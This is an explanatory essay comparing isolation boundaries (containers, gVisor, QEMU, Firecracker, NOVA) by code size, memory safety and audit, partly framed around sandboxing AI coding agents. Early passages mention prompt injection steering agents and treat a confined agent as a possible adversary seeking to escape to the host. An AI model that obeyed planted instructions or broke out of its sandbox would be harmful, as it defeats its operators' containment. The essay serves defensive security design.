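# Codebase size, memory safety and audit as grounds for trusting software isolation boundaries

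## What an isolation boundary is and which code it depends on

An isolation boundary is the software and hardware that stop code on one side from reading, changing or controlling anything on the other. Cloud companies depend on these boundaries to run programs from many customers on one machine, and developers now use the same software to confine AI agents. The confined system is called the guest, and the machine and operating system that run it are called the host. Engineers call it an escape when a guest gains access that the boundary should have prevented, either to the host or to another guest.

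People who build and choose these boundaries disagree about what makes one trustworthy. Some look at the amount of code, some at the programming language, and some at how hard others have already searched the code for flaws. The disagreement is hard to follow without knowing which code stands between a guest and its host, which a coding agent illustrates well.

A coding agent is a language model with a programming task and a command line. It can do little without running packages installed from public registries and programs it has just written. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* warns that because such tools choose their actions as they go, instructions planted in a file or web page can steer them, which is called prompt injection. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), a design for an agent sandbox on Apple computers, treats the agent as an adversary with full privileges inside the sandbox,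 whatever made it hostile. This seems the right starting assumption, since a malicious package has the same access as the agent that installed it. In Prasakis's informal survey of 68 coding-agent users, recruited through personal and university contacts, fewer than 40% ran their agents in a sandbox, but this is only anecdotal evidence.

### One packet and one disk write

The developer could put the agent in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. A hypervisor is the privileged software that divides a processor and its memory among virtual machines. On Linux this is usually KVM, which is part of the kernel. A virtual machine monitor, or VMM, is a host program that sets up the virtual machine and supplies its devices. QEMU is a large general-purpose VMM, and Firecracker is a minimal one that Amazon Web Services released in 2018. The VMM imitates devices such as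 a disk or a network card in software, which is called device emulation, and so it processes data that the guest controls.

The agent now installs a package, and the installer sends a request to a registry. It does this through a system call, which is how a program ordinarily gets a service from a kernel. The guest kernel wraps the request in network headers and passes the packet to its network driver. All of this happens inside the guest. If the guest kernel has a flaw, the agent may be able to take it over, but the agent would still be inside the virtual machine.

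The driver addresses a virtual network card that Firecracker presents using virtio, an open standard for such devices. The driver leaves the packet in guest memory, adds its address and length to a shared queue, and signals the device. The signal makes the processor switch from the guest to KVM, which identifies the reason for the switch and alerts the VMM. The VMM reads the queue entry, checks that the address and length point inside the guest's own memory, and writes the packet to a TAP device, a network interface that exists only in software. The host kernel then typically acts as a router and firewall, according to Majkowski's *Virtual networking 101*, which draws on work on Cloudflare's servers. The kernel forwards the packet or rewrites its addresses, and a driver for the real card sends it out.

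By then the packet has gone through the networking code of two kernels. *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines* (Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift, 2020) measured the added delay and found that a round trip took 371 microseconds from a Firecracker guest, compared with 146 from the bare host.

A disk write follows much the same route. The installer saves a file, and the guest kernel's file system decides which numbered blocks of the virtual disk will hold it. A virtio driver queues the blocks, and KVM alerts the VMM. Firecracker's virtual disk is a file on the host, so the VMM makes a system call to write the bytes to that file, and the host's file system and disk driver do the rest. Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020), in *Firecracker*, present giving the guest blocks rather than files as a security choice. File systems are large and complex, and a guest that deals only in blocks can't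 exercise most of the host's file-system features.

The reduction is hard to see in a plain line count. While a benchmark wrote files, Anjali and colleagues saw about 3,800 lines run in the host's ext4 file system for Firecracker and 4,200 for a container. But a Firecracker guest has much less influence than a container over what those lines do, because it chooses only an offset and contents within one file, not file names, links or permissions.

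The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the code and hardware that must work correctly for the boundary to hold. It consists of the VMM, KVM, the rest of the host kernel and the processor, but not the guest kernel. Reachable code is the part of the TCB whose behaviour the guest can influence. For example, the host's graphics card driver is in the TCB because it runs with full kernel privilege, so a fault in it could compromise everything else on the machine. But an agent whose virtual machine has only a disk and a network card ordinarily has no way to reach that driver.

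### Four designs, by what the guest can reach

A container is a group of ordinary processes to which the host kernel gives a private view of files, processes and network. It has no guest kernel, so the host kernel handles the agent's system calls directly. A filter called seccomp can block some calls. Docker, a container tool, blocks 44 of roughly 350 by default, by Anjali and colleagues' count. Blocking many more is difficult because it breaks software. Agache and colleagues cite a finding that a typical Ubuntu installation needs 224 different calls to run without problems. Code in the container can therefore reach most of the host kernel's main interface, and a flaw behind any permitted call could let it escape.

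A user-space kernel is a program that answers the confined program's system calls so that few of them reach the host kernel. The best known is gVisor, which Google wrote in Go. Its main process, the Sentry, handled 237 system calls itself in the version that Anjali and colleagues tested. *A Fresh Look at the Architecture and Performance of Contemporary Isolation Platforms* (2021) describes how the Sentry must go through a companion process, the Gofer, to access files. The agent reaches the Sentry first, and reaches the host kernel only through the calls that the Sentry's own filter permits. Anjali and colleagues counted 53 permitted calls, or 68 with the host's networking switched on; *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026), a comparison of products for running model-written code, gives 84. Perot and Chen (2026), in *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, run whole agents this way, giving the agent's process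 administrator rights that don't apply on the host. They also build a browser package inside gVisor, assuming that its code might be malicious, a situation close to what a coding agent faces daily.

A full virtual machine with QEMU gives the agent a complete guest kernel. The agent cannot make host system calls directly, but it can reach KVM and whichever emulated devices the operator has attached. QEMU offers more than 40 of these, including USB, video and audio devices. An agent that took control of QEMU would gain whatever access QEMU has to the host. Agache and colleagues report that QEMU can require up to 270 distinct system calls, more than any other package on the Ubuntu release examined, which makes it difficult to write a tight system-call filter for it.

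A microVM keeps the guest kernel and KVM but replaces QEMU with a VMM that has very few devices. Firecracker offers network and disk devices, a serial port and part of an old keyboard controller. A helper program, the jailer, puts the VMM in a restrictive sandbox before the guest starts. Agache and colleagues report that this sandbox permits 24 system calls, while Anjali and colleagues, writing in the same year about nearly the same version, report 36. Mixed designs also exist, such as Kata Containers, which looks to the user like a container but starts a hypervisor and a small guest kernel.

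Anthropic's guide gives gVisor and virtual machines the same grade for isolation strength, provided they are set up correctly, so it doesn't rank microVMs above gVisor. It adds that a virtual machine's security "depends heavily on the hypervisor and device emulation code".

Measurements of how much host kernel code each platform runs complicate the ranking further. Anjali and colleagues ran the same four kinds of workload (processor, network, memory and file writing) on each platform and recorded which of the host kernel's 806,318 lines executed at least once. A process with no isolation used 63,163 lines, Firecracker 77,392, a container 90,595 and gVisor 91,161. Both of the newer designs, Firecracker and gVisor, therefore ran more host kernel code than the process with no isolation, and gVisor ran slightly more than the container it was meant to improve on.

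That result comes from well-behaved benchmarks, so it gives only a lower bound on the code a hostile guest could cause to run. An attacker in a container can try hundreds of system calls that no benchmark uses, while an attacker in a microVM must first get past the VMM's system-call filter, even after taking over the VMM. The systems also differ in how often they run the same code and how much control a guest has over it. In the memory test, one kernel function ran more than a million times for the container and 5,382 times for gVisor. Anjali and colleagues did not measure QEMU, and both products have changed since 2020.

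### How much code there is

Published sizes for these components differ in age and in what they count. Agache and colleagues give figures for most of the virtual machine software. For the Linux kernel, *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines*, by the technology blogger sk, reports counts from four tools run on a single release candidate in June 2026. Two hosting vendors have published competing figures, one for KVM in *The Mighty (micro)Virtual Machine* (Huici) and one for QEMU in *Firecracker vs QEMU* (Bunea, 2026). The comparison also includes crosvm, the Google VMM from which Firecracker descends; Cloud Hypervisor, a VMM that Intel started and that shares much code with Firecracker; and seL4, a small kernel whose developers have produced machine-checked proofs about its code. A dash means that no size is given.

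| Component | Language | Approximate size in lines | Date and counting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | C, with some assembly and Rust | 32.4 million | June 2026, version 7.2-rc1; whole source tree, without comments and blank lines (sk) |
| KVM, within the Linux kernel | C | 120,000 | 2020; rule not stated (Agache and colleagues) |
| | | 200,000 to 250,000 | 2026; an order-of-magnitude estimate (Huici) |
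| QEMU | C | over 1.4 million | Version 4.2, 2020 paper; rule not stated (Agache and colleagues) |
| | | nearly 2 million | January 2026; rule not stated (Bunea) |
| Firecracker | Rust | 50,000 | 2020; includes automated tests and generated code (Agache and colleagues) |
| crosvm | Rust | over 100,000 | 2020; worked out from the remark that Firecracker has fewer than half its lines (Agache and colleagues) |
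| Cloud Hypervisor | Rust | – | – |
| gVisor | Go | – | – |
| seL4 | C | – | – |

Some of the disagreement comes from the counting tools. On the same copy of Linux, sk counted 30.5 million lines of code with the tool cloc and 32.4 million with tokei, mostly because cloc by default skips a type of file that describes hardware. Including comments and blank lines raises the totals to 40.4 and 42.6 million. A crude count of every line in every file, including documentation, gives 43.2 million, about 40% more than the lowest count. Linux Pro Magazine's *More than 43 Million Lines of Code in Linux Kernel 7.2* (2026) attributes its figure of 43 million to cloc, but cloc did not produce that figure in sk's test.

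Line counts also differ in what they include. Firecracker's 50,000 lines include tests, which never run on a production server. The Linux source tree includes drivers for hardware that most machines lack, and sk puts the driver for AMD graphics cards alone at about 6.35 million lines. Anjali and colleagues' experiment gives a figure of 806,318 lines for an older kernel, but their coverage tool counts only lines that produce instructions in the kernel as built. The measured size of Linux could differ by a factor of forty depending on whether one counts the source tree or the program on one server.

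The choice that matters most for security is where to draw the TCB. Huici, whose company sells a platform built on virtual machines, compares about 250,000 lines of trusted code for a virtual machine with about 40 million for a container, and calls the numbers rough. The first figure covers only KVM, leaving out the VMM and the host kernel that routed the agent's packet and stored its file. The second covers the entire kernel tree, including every driver. Agache and colleagues, who have as much reason as anyone to advertise a small TCB, concede that Firecracker "inherits a larger trusted compute base" by relying on Linux for scheduling, storage and networking. A virtual machine probably exposes less host code than a container, but the 160 to 1 ratio between Huici's figures doesn't measure how much less.

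### Memory errors and logic errors

The flaws that let a guest escape fall into two broad kinds. The first is the memory error, which violates memory safety, the guarantee that a program only reads or writes memory inside live objects it is allowed to use. One common form is the out-of-bounds access, where a program reads or writes past the end of the memory set aside for a piece of data. The VMM checks the packet's address and length to prevent this. Another is use after free, where a program releases a piece of memory but keeps a pointer to it, then uses the pointer after the memory holds something else. Either error can let a guest read the VMM's secrets or overwrite the data the VMM uses to decide what to do next, which in the worst case gives the guest control of the VMM.

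A logic error makes a program do the wrong thing even though every memory access is valid. The program may check permissions on one file and then open another, or give a guest access to a device that isn't assigned to it. Such errors can be as serious as memory-safety errors, and can also allow an escape from the isolation boundary.

The distinction matters because C leaves memory safety entirely to the programmer, while Rust and Go, used with care, enforce most of it. Both also allow unsafe code, in which the programmer is again responsible for memory safety. No programming language can detect that a program has opened the wrong file.

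### The expected number of reachable flaws

The quantities in the dispute fit into one formula. For each component *i* of the TCB, let $N_i$ be its size in thousands of lines, $d_i$ its flaw density, meaning the number of undiscovered security flaws per thousand lines, and $r_i$ the share of its code that the guest can reach. The expected number of reachable flaws is then

$$\lambda = \sum_i N_i \, d_i \, r_i$$

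and if flaws occur independently of one another, the chance that there are none is

$$P(\text{none}) = e^{-\lambda}.$$

The second line is the standard result for rare, independent events (the Poisson distribution). Writing less code lowers *N*. The choice of language and audit both affect *d*. Audit here means any deliberate search for flaws, whether by human review, paid bounties, AI systems or fuzzing, which runs a program on many generated inputs and watches for faults. Design affects *r*, by removing a device or adding a filter.

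Suppose, with invented densities, that every component has 0.01 undiscovered flaws per thousand lines, and that the guest can reach a tenth of QEMU's 1.4 million lines, half of KVM's 120,000, and a tenth of a host kernel with 800,000 lines in use. The three terms are then 1.4, 0.6 and 0.8, so $\lambda$ is 2.8 and the chance of no reachable flaw is about 6%. If Firecracker replaces QEMU and the guest can reach half of its 50,000 lines, the VMM's term falls to 0.25, $\lambda$ falls to 1.65, and the chance of no reachable flaw rises to 19%. Cutting the VMM's code by 96% therefore removes 41% of the expected flaws. Even a flawless VMM would raise the chance to only about 25%, because the guest can still reach KVM and the host kernel. Other densities would give other percentages, but improving one component would still leave the flaws expected in the others.

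The formula's assumptions are false to varying degrees. One is that flaws are spread evenly through each component. Agache and colleagues cite work that found only 3% of kernel bugs in frequently used code paths, and say that the kernel paths the VMM uses are largely the same ones. If so, the density of flaws in the kernel code that Firecracker relies on is far below the kernel's average, and the example's term for the host kernel is too large. A container benefits less, because hostile code inside it can seek out the rarely used paths.

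Flaws are also not independent, because programmers repeat their mistakes and products share code. Within one product, this clustering does not change the expected number of flaws, but it raises the chance of having none above $e^{-\lambda}$, because the flaws concentrate in some programs and leave others clean. Across products, a single flaw in shared code can cause two boundaries to fail. Firecracker and crosvm, for example, draw on a common library of components.

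The sum also treats every reachable flaw as equally serious, though many only crash the VMM. In a design with a jailer, a guest that controls the VMM still needs a second flaw to reach the host, and the sum doesn't reflect that an attack requires both. Some dangers lie outside the counted code, such as a careless configuration or a processor that leaks data between guests through its timing. Agache and colleagues recommend several precautions against such leaks, including switching off a processor feature.

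Finally, the terms change over time. Linux gained about 563,000 lines between version 7.1 and the first release candidate for 7.2, by sk's count. Also, *d* covers only undiscovered flaws, but a machine can keep running code with a known flaw for months. Patch lag is the time between a flaw being fixed in the source code and the fix running on a given machine. A machine with a long patch lag can be vulnerable even when *d* is low.

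Nobody has measured *d* or *r* well enough to settle by calculation which code to trust, so positions differ. Huici argues for trusting small code. Agache and colleagues agree on size and add a memory-safe language, but their paper also defends keeping Linux's scheduler and network code because such components "can take decades to get right", which is an argument for trusting code that many people have already examined. The developers of seL4 rely on formal verification, a machine-checked proof that code satisfies a written specification. The proof reduces *d* to zero for whatever the specification covers. Anthropic advises companies with high-security needs to layer several controls so that they don't depend on any single boundary.

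## The case for small boundaries

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) presents the conclusions of a panel that advised the US Air Force on how people with different security clearances could safely share one computer. The hard case was a user who was authorized to log in and then wrote programs to take over the machine. A malicious package inside a sandbox is in much the same position today.

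The panel proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks each attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the user running the program may do. The mechanism had to resist tampering and check every access. It also had to be small enough for analysis and tests, "the completeness of which can be assured".

The panel had a low opinion of the usual alternative, which was to hire a "tiger team" to break into the system and then repair the flaws it found. Every tiger team the panel knew of had succeeded. But even if one had failed, Anderson argues, nobody would have known whether the system was secure or the team just wasn't good enough. Only a complete search for flaws could settle that, and such a search is feasible only for something small.

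The report tests this on the Honeywell 635 computer and its GCOS III operating system. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own memory, but most of GCOS III ran with that check suspended. Relying on GCOS III to do the checking itself would require complete analysis of the system and its supporting software, 200,000 to 300,000 instructions in all, and the panel thought this was plainly too much. By 2020 counts, Firecracker and KVM together total about 170,000 lines. A line of C or Rust usually compiles to several instructions, so this boundary, one of the smallest in commercial use today, may well be larger than the system the panel rejected for its size.

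Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder made smallness a general rule in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), parts of which are reprinted for students in Levchenko's *Principles* (2017). They called the rule economy of mechanism: "Keep the design as simple and small as possible". They argued that users notice ordinary bugs because these disrupt their work, but a flaw that allows unwanted access can go unnoticed indefinitely because nobody tries that access path in normal use. Finding such a flaw takes line-by-line inspection, which requires small and simple code to succeed.

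### Why less code might mean fewer escapes

The simplest reason to keep a boundary small is that a programmer can make a mistake on any line. The number of lines is the *N* in the formula for the expected number of reachable flaws, so halving *N* halves that number, other things being equal.

A small boundary also has fewer parts that can interact. InformIT's *Design Principles for Security Mechanisms*, a textbook chapter that builds on Saltzer and Schroeder, points out that fewer interactions leave fewer checks to get right on the data that passes between parts. Its example is the mail program sendmail, which read its settings from a binary file that administrators compiled from a text file, an arrangement that created three interfaces. The number of possible interactions also grows faster than the number of parts. Firecracker's original four devices can form 6 pairs, while QEMU's forty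 can form 780. The devices in most of those pairs probably never affect each other, but a reviewer has to establish that.

One person can also understand the whole of a small program. At 1,000 lines per working day, which is a generous estimate, a reviewer would need ten weeks to read Firecracker's 50,000 lines and more than five years to read QEMU's 1.4 million. By then, other people would have changed much of the QEMU code the reviewer had read. QEMU's reviewers therefore have to divide the work, which makes it easy to miss flaws caused by incompatible assumptions between parts that different people read.

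These reasons usually favor the same design, but they can conflict. Splitting a program into many separate processes reduces the amount of code that runs with high privilege, but it adds interfaces between them. A very short program can also be too intricate for anyone to follow.

### Firecracker removes devices

Agache and colleagues at Amazon Web Services made Firecracker largely by deleting code. They started from Google's crosvm and took out the USB and graphics devices and a protocol for sharing the host's files with the guest. The 2020 version had no BIOS (the firmware that starts an ordinary PC) and no PCI (the standard way of connecting devices inside a computer). It could not move a running virtual machine to another host, and it could not boot Windows without significant changes.

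Of the four devices that remained, the partial keyboard controller takes fewer than 50 lines of Rust, the serial port about 250, and the virtual disk about 1,400. The paper gives no separate figure for the network card. At the reading speed assumed above, one person could read the virtual disk's code in a day and a half.

Amazon could delete this much because it knew what its guests would run. Firecracker had to run Linux programs for Lambda, a service that runs short pieces of customers' code on demand, and those programs did not need a sound card. Amazon also had a commercial reason to want a small VMM. The smallest Lambda functions had 128 MB of memory. QEMU used about 131 MB for each virtual machine, more than the customer's program had, while Firecracker used about 3 MB.

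However, a small program has not necessarily been in use for long. After Firecracker split from crosvm, its developers added over 20,000 lines and changed another 30,000. Much of the code was therefore new or recently altered when the paper appeared, and could have had more flaws per line than older code.

The designers also planned for the VMM to fail. They describe the jailer as protection against a hypothetical bug that would let a guest run its own code inside the VMM. Each microVM has its own Firecracker process, and the jailer restricts that process as follows:

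- It confines the process to a directory that holds only the Firecracker program, the network interface, some resource-control files and whatever that microVM needs, such as its disk image.
- It gives the process a separate view of the host's other processes and networks, and removes its administrator privileges.
- It restricts the arguments of the 24 system calls that it permits, and it allows 30 kinds of device-control request, 22 of which KVM needs.

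A guest that captured the VMM would still need a second flaw, and it could look for one only through this narrow interface. The designers presumably added the jailer because they did not expect 50,000 lines to be free of flaws.

The paper gives much better evidence for Firecracker's speed than for its security. It reports boot times, memory use, and disk and network performance in detail, but it lists isolation among the qualities that "remain stubbornly qualitative" and includes no experiment that measures it. The argument for security rests on hardware virtualization, precautions against leaks through the processor, the use of Rust, and testing. This is a vendor's judgement about its own product, but it carries some weight because Amazon runs code from hundreds of thousands of customers behind this boundary and would suffer badly if it failed.

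### NOVA moves code out of the core

Firecracker shrinks the VMM but keeps the Linux kernel underneath it. NOVA, which began at the Technical University of Dresden, replaces that kernel too. Steinberg and Kauer, in *NOVA* (2010), criticize existing virtualization software as "unduly large and therefore prone to attacks". In later slides, Steinberg (2013) explains that he concentrates on the most privileged part because an attacker who takes over the hypervisor gets every virtual machine at once.

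The design follows two principles, which Steinberg (2009) states in *NOVA*, a talk given before the paper. The developers split the virtualization layer into small components and give each only the privileges it needs. The privileged core, or microhypervisor, has only a few jobs: separating memory, sharing out processor time, and passing messages between components. NOVA's source repository lists device drivers, network protocols and policies among the services that can run as ordinary programs outside the core. The VMMs also run there (Genode, *Execution on the NOVA microhypervisor (base-nova)*), and each virtual machine has its own.

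QEMU and Firecracker are also ordinary programs, so the more important difference is that Linux runs its drivers, file systems and network code with full privilege and NOVA doesn't. A flaw in a NOVA network driver should expose only what that driver was allowed to use.

Steinberg and Kauer claim a TCB at least ten times smaller than that of existing systems. Moving a driver out of the TCB reduces the damage a flaw in it can do, but a guest that stores files still depends on the disk driver to return the right data, wherever the driver runs.

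Even that benefit depends on the hardware. Disks and network cards can write to memory without going through the processor, so a hostile driver with no special privileges could tell its device to overwrite the memory of another guest or the hypervisor. An IOMMU, a hardware unit that limits which memory each device can reach, prevents this if the hypervisor uses it. According to Help Net Security's *NOVA microhypervisor brings AMD DMA isolation to shared AI infrastructure*, NOVA gained this protection on AMD machines only in 2026. The head of BlueRock, which released the new version, told the outlet that drivers are usually the lowest-quality part of an operating system. He has a product to promote, but if he is right, moving drivers out of the core removes a larger share of its flaws than of its code.

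NOVA has had much less use than Linux. Help Net Security still describes it as experimental, sixteen years after the original paper. Agache and colleagues rejected NOVA and a similar system, Muen, because neither had the maturity, platform independence or operational qualities Amazon needed. They preferred a larger core their staff already knew how to run.

### A calculation for two monitors

The formula from the previous section shows how much smallness could be worth. This version covers only the VMM and leaves out KVM and the host kernel. The flaw density *d* and the reachable share *r* are again assumptions, not measurements. Let *d* be 0.01 flaws per thousand lines for both programs. Suppose the guest can reach a fifth of QEMU and all of Firecracker, which is harsh on Firecracker, given the tests in its line count. Then

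$$\lambda_{\text{QEMU}} = 1400 \times 0.01 \times 0.2 = 2.8, \qquad e^{-2.8} \approx 6\%$$

$$\lambda_{\text{Firecracker}} = 50 \times 0.01 \times 1 = 0.5, \qquad e^{-0.5} \approx 61\%$$

QEMU has about a 6% chance of containing no reachable flaw, and Firecracker has about a 61% chance. Firecracker's code is newer and may be worse, but it would need 5.6 times as many flaws per line as QEMU's before this advantage disappeared.

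The result depends heavily on *d*, however:

| Assumed flaws per thousand lines | QEMU: expected flaws | QEMU: chance of none | Firecracker: expected flaws | Firecracker: chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.28 | 76% | 0.05 | 95% |
| 0.01 | 2.8 | 6% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 0.1 | 28 | almost 0% | 5 | 0.7% |

A smaller codebase most improves the chance that a program has no flaws when flaws are neither very rare nor common. If they are very rare, even the large program probably has none. If they are common, even the small program almost certainly has at least one, which is all an attacker needs. Nobody knows whether real VMMs fall between these extremes.

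### Do flaws grow in proportion to lines?

The calculation also assumes that twice as much code has twice as many flaws. Researchers have tested this mostly on ordinary bugs, by comparing the parts of a single product, with mixed results.

*Quantitative Analysis of Faults and Failures in a Complex Software System* (Fenton and Ohlsson, 2000) found that a few modules of a large telecommunications system contained most of its faults, but neither size nor complexity explained which ones. *An Investigation into the Functional Form of the Size-Defect Relationship for Software Modules* (Koru, Zhang and colleagues, 2009) examined four large products, including Mozilla and Eclipse, and found that larger modules had more defects. The number of defects grew more slowly than module size, however, so smaller modules had more defects per line.

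If whole programs behaved like that, the case for Firecracker would be weaker but still hold. Suppose, for illustration, that expected flaws grow with the square root of the reachable code. With QEMU kept at 2.8, Firecracker's expected number rises from 0.5 to about 1.2, and its chance of having no flaw falls from 61% to about 31%, which is still five times QEMU's chance. But the studies compared parts of the same product, so applying their findings to two programs written by different teams in different languages is questionable.

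In *Evaluating Complexity, Code Churn, and Developer Activity Metrics as Indicators of Software Vulnerabilities*, Shin, Meneely and colleagues (2011) studied security flaws in the Firefox browser and Red Hat's version of the Linux kernel. They tested 28 measures of how complex each file was, how much it had changed, and how developers had worked on it. In both products, 24 of the measures distinguished files with known vulnerabilities from the rest. Models that combined the three types of measure found over 80% of the vulnerable files. Compared with choosing files at random, the models would have cut the number of files to inspect by over 71%, but the number of lines by only just over 28%. The models evidently picked large files, so size probably accounts for a good part of their success.

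These studies don't show that size predicts vulnerabilities better than complexity or rate of change. Measures of complexity tend to rise with code length, so the two are hard to separate, and a record of frequent changes is also useful evidence. A buyer comparing two VMMs should consider both the size of each and how quickly it is changing.

Vendors tend to skip these qualifications. Huici writes that a bigger TCB means "a bigger probability that *something* in there is exploitable". This is a reasonable guess, but he doesn't say how much bigger. His evidence is a list of container escapes, which he describes as curated, not complete. He gives no matching list for virtual machines, so the list can't show how the two compare. Bunea says Firecracker "prioritizes security through a minimal codebase", which describes the design's aim but offers no evidence that it worked.

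### What happens to the missing features

The most practical objection to small boundaries is that people wanted the features the designers removed. Some users will stay with the larger product. Others will add the features back, and their code may be as exposed to the guest as the code the designers deleted.

Amazon's own system has an example in Lambda's MicroManager, a host program that exchanges messages with a small program inside each microVM to deliver requests and collect results. Agache and colleagues say this protocol is important for security because it separates one customer's microVM from a control system that serves all customers. The MicroManager reads data that a hostile guest could have written, so it belongs to the TCB, but it isn't part of Firecracker's 50,000 lines. A developer who confines a coding agent may add similar code on a smaller scale. Firecracker can't share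 a host folder, so the developer might write a script to copy the agent's work out of the virtual machine. If that script runs on the host and mishandles a malicious file name, the VMM's small size doesn't protect the host.

The core also faces pressure to add features. The 2020 design left out PCI, but Firecracker 1.13 added it as an option, and GCVE's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) records an out-of-bounds write in that added code. Version 1.14 added a persistent-memory device and a way to give a running guest more memory, and version 1.16 added early support for attaching and removing devices while the guest runs. Some of the original omissions limited performance enough to make additions likely. In the 2020 tests, a Firecracker guest managed around 13,000 small disk reads per second on hardware capable of over 340,000, because the simple disk device handled requests one at a time. The developers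 said they expected to fix this.

Defenders of small boundaries can answer that it matters where the extra code goes and who has to run it. Firecracker's PCI support is off by default, so an operator who doesn't need it can keep that code out of the guest's reach. A feature is also less dangerous in a separate process with few privileges than inside the hypervisor, which is the reasoning behind NOVA. I think this answer is mostly right, but it means a buyer can't rely on the figure of 50,000 lines, which describes Firecracker in 2020. The relevant number for a particular machine is the size of the current version with its chosen options, plus the size of every other program on the host that reads what the guest writes.

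## The case for memory-safe languages

Even the smallest isolation boundary contains some code, and writing that code in a memory-safe language reduces memory errors, a dangerous class of flaw. The formula for reachable flaws multiplies code size by flaw density, so the benefit of lower density compounds with that of any reduction in size.

### How a language prevents memory errors

A small example shows what happens to an out-of-bounds write. Imagine a device that receives messages from a guest. It sets aside a 64-byte buffer, and the guest supplies both the message and its length. The copying step in C might look like this:

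```c
char buf[64];
memcpy(buf, message, len);    /* the guest chose len */
```

If the guest gives a length of 100, the VMM copies 100 bytes into the 64-byte buffer. The last 36 overwrite whatever the VMM keeps after the buffer, which might be a pointer or the address of the code to run next. The VMM may crash or keep running with data that the guest chose. A careful programmer would first check that the length is at most 64, but C doesn't require the check.

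Here is the same mistake in safe Rust:

```rust
let mut buf = [0u8; 64];
buf[..len].copy_from_slice(&message[..len]);
```

A Rust array has a known length, and the compiler inserts a check against that length before the copy. If copying 100 bytes would overrun the array, the check fails and the program stops before writing anything. Go makes the same kind of check. *Rust for Secure Backend Development* (2026) reports compiling a representative program with an out-of-bounds write and seeing the protection that Rust's rules predict.

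The guest can still use the programmer's mistake to stop the VMM. Firecracker runs a separate VMM process for each microVM, so a guest that does this shuts down only itself. In a host program that serves many customers, the same mistake would cause an outage for all of them.

A length check doesn't prevent use after free. For example, when the guest resets the device, C allows the device to release the buffer and still write the next message there.

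Go prevents this with a garbage collector, which runs as part of the program and frees only the objects the program can no longer reach. The device still has a pointer to the buffer, so the buffer stays in memory. But the collector uses processor time at moments the programmer doesn't fully control. Phone modems can't tolerate the resulting delays, according to Jacobs in *Google adds Rust to Pixel 10 modem to block attacks*.

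Rust has no garbage collector. Each value has one owner, usually a variable, and the program releases the value when its owner goes out of scope. Other code may borrow the value through a reference, and the compiler enforces two rules on borrowing. A reference can't outlive the value it refers to, and if a reference can change the value, no other reference to it can be in use at the same time. The reset mistake breaks the first rule, so the compiler rejects it. The second rule stops one thread from resizing a queue while another is reading it. Go lacks the second rule, and badly coordinated threads can occasionally break its memory safety.

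None of these checks catches logic errors. *Rust for Secure Backend Development* reproduces a classification of the SANS Top 25, a list of common software weaknesses, in which Rust fully prevents 24% of them and gives no protection against 48%. The unprotected group includes path traversal, in which a file name makes a program open a file outside the directory it should stay in. The percentages don't account for how often each weakness occurs or how much harm it does. *Evaluating and Improving Static Application Security Testing Tools for Rust* (2026) collected 320 vulnerabilities of 84 types from Rust programs over five years. Unsafe code can also reintroduce memory errors.

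### Android's figures since 2019

The case for changing languages began with the share of vulnerabilities caused by memory errors. According to SoS-VO's *SoS Musings #72*, Microsoft attributed about 70% of software vulnerabilities to memory errors in a 2019 presentation, and Google found that they made up more than 70% of critical vulnerabilities in its Chrome browser. Both companies were describing products built largely in C and C++. The figures show how large the benefit of switching could be, but not whether another language would deliver it.

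Memory errors have caused a shrinking share of Android's vulnerabilities since its developers began to prioritize memory-safe languages for new code around 2019. The share fell from 76% in 2019 to 24% in 2024, according to Google (2024). *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) puts it below 20% for 2025, in data that cover Google's own code and outside open-source code in five languages. Vander Stoep published in November, but Android's 90-day patch window made the year's figures nearly final.

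The share of memory-safety vulnerabilities can fall just because other flaws become more common, so the counts matter too. The Hacker News (2025) gives 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities for 2019. Google projected 36 for 2024, based on 27 by September. Together with the shares, these counts imply that Android had about 290 vulnerabilities of all kinds in 2019 and 150 in 2024. Memory errors fell by 84%, while all other flaws rose from about 70 to about 114, which suggests that the improvement was specific to memory errors. Android also grew over those years, so the rise in other flaws doesn't mean its programmers became more careless.

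Vander Stoep also compares the density of memory-safety vulnerabilities in Rust with that in C and C++. In Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, developers had found one potential vulnerability, a buffer overflow in an image library that they fixed before release. That is 0.2 per million lines. He gives a historical figure of about 1,000 per million for C and C++, and so claims a reduction of more than a thousandfold.

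An estimate based on one flaw is imprecise, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. If flaws turn up at random, finding one in 5 million lines is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 1.1 per million. Even that rate would be about 900 times lower than the figure for C and C++. A more serious problem is that Vander Stoep doesn't say which years or which code the historical figure covers.

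Google also found that Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions and spent about 25% less time in review than C++ changes of similar size. For medium and large changes, developers had to undo Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes. The comparison includes only Google's own Android developers, many of whom write both languages. These figures measure general quality, and a team may pick Rust for particular kinds of task, so they provide little direct evidence about escapes. They are evidence against the common objection that safer code must be slower to produce.

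### Why Google leaves most old code alone

The share of memory errors in Android had already fallen by two-thirds by 2024, when most of its code was still in memory-unsafe languages. Google disagrees with the view in Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026) that eliminating these errors often means rewriting large C and C++ codebases over several years at great expense.

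Google's explanation is that flaws are concentrated in new and recently changed code. Older code has fewer because people have had time to find and fix them. If each flaw has the same chance of discovery every year, flaw density falls exponentially with the age of the code:

$$d(t) = d_0 \, e^{-t/\tau}$$

Here $d_0$ is the flaw density in new code, *t* is the code's age, and $\tau$ is the average time a flaw survives. Google calculates from flaw lifetimes in Android and Chromium that five-year-old code has 7.4 times fewer flaws per line than new code, which corresponds to a $\tau$ of 2.5 years. Google also cites a 2022 study of open-source software by Alexopoulos and colleagues, which implies a factor of 3.4, or a $\tau$ of about four years.

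Google then simulated a codebase that doubles every six years while its new development moves to memory-safe languages over ten years. The number of memory errors fell sharply even though the amount of unsafe code kept growing for a while, because most of that code was getting older and developers were removing flaws faster than they added them. *A practical guide to transitioning to MSLs*, also from Google, likewise concludes that companies can switch to memory-safe languages for new code without rewriting existing code.

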